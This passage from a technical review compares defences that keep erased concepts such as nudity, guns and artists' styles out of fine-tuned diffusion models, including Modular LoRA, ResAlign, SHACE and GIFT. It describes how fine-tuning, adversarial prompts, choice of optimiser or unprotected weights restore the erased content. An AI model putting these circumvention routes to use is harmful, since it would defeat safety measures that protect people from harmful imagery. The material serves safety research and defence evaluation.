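These results also conflict with the SPQR finding that UCE is unusually robust. Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog nearly doubled UCE's nudity rate. In the tests of Suriyakumar and colleagues, UCE's rate of unsafe pictures rose only from 64.9% to 67.0% after fine-tuning, while ESD's rose from 54.7% to 84.0%. Those tests covered self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, and used Q16 to classify the pictures. UCE had removed little of this content, so fine-tuning had little to restore. A small rise after fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't show that an erased model is safe.

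### Why unrelated pictures can revive a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. Let C be the set of directions that erasure has cleared and S the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. If C and S overlap, training can put something back into C even though the new pictures don't show the erased concept. They derive a lower bound on this effect:

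‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

The left side is the size of the fine-tuning gradient within C. In this model, α_t is the share of the picture's variance that remains after noising, and γ measures the overlap between S and C.

The bound doesn't support their conclusion that any overlap makes some recovery inevitable. Their γ is the smallest overlap over all the directions involved, so it is zero if even one direction of fine-tuning is perpendicular to C. The bound is then also zero, and the concept may or may not return. The general idea is still plausible and resembles the account of sensitive directions in language models. It would explain why the effect of the fine-tuning method can depend on the erasure method, since each changes its own set of directions.

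Fine-tuning can quickly restore erased concepts. After researchers used MACE to erase ten celebrities from a diffusion model, 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back.

### Do the methods rank as they do for language models?

LoRA does not reliably protect language or diffusion models. When researchers fine-tuned language models on harmful data and searched for the most damaging settings, LoRA and full fine-tuning did almost equal damage. The closest image result comes from the dog experiment, where DreamBooth and LoRA had similar averages. This is comparable only if DreamBooth trained the whole denoising network, as it usually does. But the dog experiment used harmless data and tested only one setting.

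The ranking of fine-tuning methods also depends on the starting model, specifically on its safety training for language models and on the erasure method for image models. Higher LoRA ranks did more harm in the image tests and in the PATCHER attacks on a language model, but not in the experiments of Taraghi and colleagues, which held α fixed.

Methods that freeze all the weights seem to behave differently in language and diffusion models. Prompt-based methods made language models less safe when trained on harmless data, and prefix-tuning was a relatively weak way to teach them harmful answers. Textual inversion may do the reverse in diffusion models. Learning a new word for a dog should not affect other prompts, but optimising a new word to recover an erased concept often worked in tests by Lu and colleagues. Those tests used objects and art styles, so they are only indirect evidence about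 harmful pictures.

None of the image studies described here makes a comparison like those of SFT, DPO and ORPO for language models. Nor do any of them compare full fine-tuning, LoRA, DoRA and textual inversion on the same erased model at equal success on the new task. The evidence on DoRA and unsafe content comes from 50 prompts and a different optimiser. For now, developers choosing between these methods have better reason to test the finished model than to trust any published ranking.

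## Which defences for diffusion models survive different fine-tuning methods?

Several newer defences aim to keep an erased concept suppressed when someone fine-tunes the model. Their developers tested them against different fine-tuning methods, and some work only if the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates.

### Training the safety module separately

*Safety Alignment Backfires* first measured how easily training on harmless pictures undoes a model's safety training. When asked for portraits signed by the artist, FLUX.1 included a signature in only 3% of its pictures. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on pictures of Pokémon characters that contained no signatures, it included one in 25%.

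They also erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and tracked when nudity came back. Unsafe pictures became more common early in training, before the model had picked up the cartoon style.

To examine this, they used LoRA for both the erasure and the fine-tuning, so that they could add or subtract each change separately. Subtracting the fine-tuning update from the original, unerased model made it draw less nudity, which suggests that the update contained something like the reverse of the erasure. They also trained on five pictures of a shoe and attached the update to the original model. The model then produced harmful pictures 62% of the time if the update had been trained on the erased model, and 32% of the time if it had been trained on the original. Both figures come from a single prompt that asked for nudity, so they illustrate the explanation but don't establish it.

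Modular LoRA follows from this idea. The developer stores the erasure as a LoRA update, ΔW_safe, and detaches it before fine-tuning. Training then produces a second update, ΔW_ft, on the original weights W₀ alone. To generate pictures, the developer adds both:

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

Training cannot undo the erasure because it is absent during training. The table shows the share of pictures with exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of prompts. The last column is also averaged over three anime-style datasets. SDD is another erasure method.

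| Erasure | How the researchers erased and fine-tuned | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Full fine-tuning for both | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| ESD | LoRA for both | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| ESD | Modular LoRA | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| SDD | Full fine-tuning for both | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| SDD | LoRA for both | 3.7% | 29.1% |
| SDD | Modular LoRA | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The fairest comparison is between Modular LoRA and ordinary LoRA, since both start from the same erased model. Full fine-tuning used a different erased model and a learning rate one-tenth as high. Detaching the module clearly helped with both erasers, but the protection was incomplete. After training on the Danbooru dataset, which contains some suggestive pictures but no explicit ones, the ESD version with Modular LoRA generated exposed body parts for 19% of the bluntest prompts, up from 8%.

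A separate result suggests that it also matters whether a developer erases a concept with full fine-tuning or with LoRA. When the researchers erased nudity with full fine-tuning, later LoRA training on Pokémon pictures barely changed the share of unsafe pictures, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When they erased it with LoRA, the same kind of training raised the share from 3.9% to 20.0%. Ordinary LoRA training may therefore be a particular risk to erasures made with LoRA.

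Modular LoRA reduces picture quality only slightly. The LoRA erasure raised the FID from 16.5 to 18.0, about the same as erasure with full fine-tuning, and the model learned new subjects about equally well. The experiments only covered LoRA updates, but the sum above would also work if ΔW_ft came from full fine-tuning of W₀.

This defence is weak because fine-tuning has to start from W₀, which can still generate unsafe images. A hosted service can keep W₀ private and reattach the safety module to every customer's model. With open weights, users would have the unsafe model and could leave out the safety module without any training. *Safety Alignment Backfires* excludes malicious users of open weights from its scope.

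### Simulating later fine-tuning during erasure

ResAlign instead builds the protection into the released weights. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, train the model with the loss

L = L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ′) − L_harm(θ)]

where θ′ is the set of weights after a simulated run of fine-tuning. L_harm is the usual denoising loss on harmful pictures with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. R penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The bracket measures how much harmful ability the simulated run restores. The design resembles Booster for language models, but the simulated runs last 5 to 30 steps instead of one.

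To reduce the bracket, the algorithm has to work out how a change in θ would affect L_harm(θ′). Tracing the effect through every training step takes so much memory that a large A100 card can handle only three steps. The researchers therefore assume that fine-tuning ends at the weights that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2γ)

which balances the loss on the new task, L_FT, against the distance from the starting weights. They set γ to 1, and the gradient they need, x, then satisfies

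(I + H)x = g

Here g is the gradient of L_harm at θ′, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT at the same point. The algorithm starts from x = 0 and replaces x with g − Hx five times. The algorithm uses only the final weights, so it works for any fine-tuning method. The first replacement gives x = g, a cruder approximation that several earlier defences use. With that approximation, the harmfulness rate after one kind of harmless fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 7% with all five replacements.

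For each update, the algorithm simulates several runs and averages their gradients. Each run uses either full fine-tuning or LoRA, with data, learning rate, length and optimiser chosen at random.

In the main test, sexual content was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the model was then fully fine-tuned for 200 steps. The harmless training pictures were either DreamBench++ pictures of people and artistic styles or pictures from DiffusionDB, which people had generated with Stable Diffusion. The table shows the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged when the models were given 931 I2P prompts. The original model's rate was 36.0%.

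| Defence | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

RECE, which led the SPQR benchmark, was again the most durable of the ordinary erasers. ResAlign also did better than two earlier defences against relearning. The method in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), which simulates fine-tuning on the erased concept itself, reached 11.3% and 15.2% on the two datasets. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, by Pan, Gao and colleagues, proposed a defence that tries to separate harmful pictures from harmless ones in the model's latent space. The better of its two versions reached 22.4% and 24.7% and raised the FID from 16.9 to 47.2.

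### Does ResAlign's protection carry over to other methods?

Li, Gu and colleagues trained three versions of ResAlign, each with a different set of simulated fine-tuning methods, and then attacked each version with four fine-tuning methods. The attacks included LyCORIS, a family of LoRA variants, and SVDiff, which trains only the singular values of the weight matrices. Neither method was in any of the simulations.

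| Simulated during erasure | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LyCORIS | SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning only | 2.8% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| LoRA only | 9.6% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Both | 3.0% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 3.6% |

A version that simulated only one of the two main fine-tuning methods was two to three times as harmful after fine-tuning with the other. Simulating both nearly removed this weakness. The language-model defence PATCHER showed a similar weakness, so the problem may be general to defences that simulate an attack.

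The benefit for methods outside the simulation is less certain. If each rate comes from one picture per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about one percentage point. The improvements for LyCORIS and SVDiff range from 0.7 to 2.0 points, so they could be due to chance. Still, all three versions kept these rates far below the original model's 36%.

DoRA training on DiffusionDB gave a similar result, with a rate of 6.9%. The rate fell to 4.8% when the researchers added LyCORIS, QLoRA and other options to the simulations. In four further tests, each with its own dataset, the rate was at most 0.5% after DreamBooth, LoRA, Custom Diffusion or SVDiff training. The original model's rate after the same training was between 32% and 36%.

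Varying the simulated data seems to matter more than varying the methods. In the DreamBench++ test, the rate was 22.7% with no simulation and 18.3% with simulations that always used the same data and settings. It fell to 3.2% when the data varied, and to 1.9% when the methods and settings varied too.

ResAlign raised the FID from 16.9 to 18.2 and barely affected the learning of new subjects. Its main drawback is that the reversed loss produces distorted, mosaic-like pictures in place of harmful content, and sometimes even for safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Replacing that loss with ESD's would give more normal pictures, but the rate of harmful pictures with ESD's loss was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% to 11.8% after LoRA training.

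### Keeping the erasure out of stable attention heads

SHACE, the defence in *Erased but Recoverable*, restricts which parts of the network can change while it erases a concept, rather than simulating attacks. Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate attention separately. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. When they fine-tuned erased models, these stable heads also ended up closest to their state in the original model. They concluded that an erasure stored in stable heads is easy to lose.

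To find the stable heads, they fine-tuned the original model on five ordinary subjects, such as a cat and a backpack, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. For each head, they compared the eight main directions of its output before and during training:

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ and U are these directions before and during training, and the norm squares and adds up the entries of the product. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if their spaces are perpendicular. A head scores well if its similarity stays high under all three methods and the size of its output changes little. SHACE then freezes the 30 best heads in the cross-attention layers and trains the rest to erase the concept, with a target like ESD's.

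Fine-tuning raised ResAlign's nudity rate from 12% to 14% with both DreamBooth and LoRA. It raised SHACE's rate from 2% to 6% with DreamBooth and to 4% with LoRA. The older erasers averaged over 50% after fine-tuning. The next table gives the share of prompts that produced the erased concept for guns and Van Gogh's style.

| Concept | Fine-tuning | ESD | UCE | ResAlign | SHACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
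| Gun | None | 2% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Gun | DreamBooth | 24% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Gun | LoRA | 6% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Van Gogh | None | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | DreamBooth | 8% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Van Gogh | LoRA | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

These rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per test. If so, ResAlign and SHACE differ by only one picture on guns under either fine-tuning method. UCE did as well as SHACE on Van Gogh's style.

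SHACE's lead over ResAlign comes mostly from stronger erasure before fine-tuning. On nudity, adversarial prompts (prompts optimised to recover the concept) succeeded against SHACE 14% of the time before fine-tuning and 26% after either DreamBooth or LoRA. Against ResAlign, they succeeded 38% of the time before fine-tuning and the rate hardly changed afterwards, so SHACE remained safer despite losing more of its protection.

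SHACE also worked against two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. BOFT multiplies the weight matrices by trained rotations, and LoHa combines two low-rank products entry by entry. After either one, the model protected by SHACE drew guns for 4% of prompts, while the model protected by ResAlign drew them for 14% after BOFT and 12% after LoHa. All the main tests trained the model on pictures of a dog, which was also one of the five subjects used to choose the heads. Training on pictures of a person or a vase gave similar results, so this overlap probably matters little.

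Freezing some attention heads clearly helped, but it may not matter much whether they are the most stable ones. With no heads frozen, DreamBooth raised the gun rate from 0% to 34%. The rate after DreamBooth was 4% with 30 random heads frozen, 4% with the 30 least stable frozen, and 6% with the 30 most stable frozen. Choosing the most stable heads helped only against adversarial prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time after DreamBooth, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that gap already existed before fine-tuning.

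After nudity erasure, SHACE had a lower FID than ResAlign (33.1 versus 37.0), and both models learned the dog as well as the original model did.

### Making harmful concepts hard to learn

The defences so far mainly protect people who train on harmless pictures. GIFT is meant for an attacker who trains on the forbidden concept. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training step. On harmless pictures, they train the whole denoising network with its usual loss. On harmful pictures, they train only the cross-attention layers, with

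L = −L_denoise + βL_noise

The first term makes the model worse at drawing the concept. The second pushes the network's internal activations towards random noise with the same mean and variance, an idea the researchers took from RepNoise for language models. They argue that without this term, the activations could still contain enough information for the concept to return.

The defence GIFT doesn't simulate any fine-tuning method. According to Abdalla and colleagues, an earlier defence, IMMA, needs a separate run for each method it is meant to resist. They tested both defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, 10 art styles and pornography, mostly using DreamBooth as the attack.

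An attacker who fine-tuned the ESD model on 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style restored the style within about 100 steps. GIFT blocked it for about 600 steps. After that, the GIFT model began to reproduce pictures like those in the training set, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. The IMMA model produced noise throughout, but IMMA also badly damaged the model's ability to draw and learn harmless subjects, which GIFT largely preserved. When the target was pornography, the GIFT model produced noisy or failed pictures, whereas the ESD model quickly recovered explicit content.

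There is little evidence on other fine-tuning methods. In the one LoRA test, an adapter trained on the ESD model recovered the erased concept, but one trained on the GIFT model did not. The paper presents its results mainly as graphs and sample pictures, without overall rates of harmful output. GIFT also protects against only one concept at a time.

### How the four defences compare

The harm figures in this table come from different prompts, detectors and training runs, so they can't rank the defences.

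| Defence | Fine-tuning methods tested | Harm remaining | Quality lost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular LoRA | LoRA, including training on a single subject | Nudity 1.8% to 6.1%, from 3.7% to 4.5% before | FID rises from 16.5 to 18.0 | The developer, and whoever fine-tunes and runs the model |
| ResAlign | Full, LoRA, DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion, SVDiff, LyCORIS, DoRA | Sexual content 1.9% to 6.9% after full fine-tuning, from 0.1% before | FID rises from 16.9 to 18.2; distorted pictures for some prompts | The original developer |
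| SHACE | DreamBooth, LoRA, Custom Diffusion, BOFT, LoHa | Nudity 2% to 6%, from 2% before | New subjects learned normally; no FID given for the original model | The original developer |
| GIFT | DreamBooth, one LoRA test | Van Gogh's style blocked for about 600 steps | Small loss on harmless subjects | The original developer |

ResAlign has the broadest evidence across fine-tuning methods. None of the four defences has a published test with textual inversion. Textual inversion leaves the network's weights unchanged, so a defence that resists changes to those weights may not stop it.

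### Accidental loss and deliberate relearning

ResAlign and SHACE both offer substantial protection when a user trains on harmless pictures, and the user doesn't have to do anything. Modular LoRA suits a hosted service.

When a model protected by ResAlign was trained only on sexually explicit pictures, as a determined user might do, its harmfulness rate reached about 24% after 200 steps, two-thirds of the original model's rate. The training also included a term that pushed the weights away from their starting point, but Li, Gu and colleagues report that this made little difference. They consider perfect resistance to harmful data very difficult and perhaps impossible. Li, Xiong and colleagues also do not guarantee that SHACE can withstand deliberate relearning.

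The attacker's choice of optimiser can matter too. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes an erasure method designed to slow relearning by plain gradient descent. When the researchers retrained erased versions of Stable Diffusion with Adam, the images closely resembled the original model's, whichever erasure method they had used. Since people usually fine-tune with Adam or one of its variants, a defence tested only against plain gradient descent may offer little protection in practice.

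*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its defence assumes nothing about the form of later fine-tuning. The defence records the inputs that each layer receives for concepts the developer wants to keep, then hardens a model that has already had a concept erased, using only weight changes perpendicular to those inputs. This takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. The gradient for a layer with input x has the form δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output, so training on inputs similar to the recorded ones leaves the perpendicular changes intact.

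That argument holds exactly only for plain gradient descent on the full weights. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and LoRA starts from a random matrix A, so either can move the weights in other directions. An attacker who trains on pictures of the erased concept can also alter the changes that keep it erased, because those pictures produce inputs outside the protected set.

An attacker may be able to avoid these defences by downloading the original, unprotected model. The researchers tested the defences mainly on versions of Stable Diffusion whose original weights are already public. Protection built into the weights can hinder a determined user only if the developer has never released the unprotected model.
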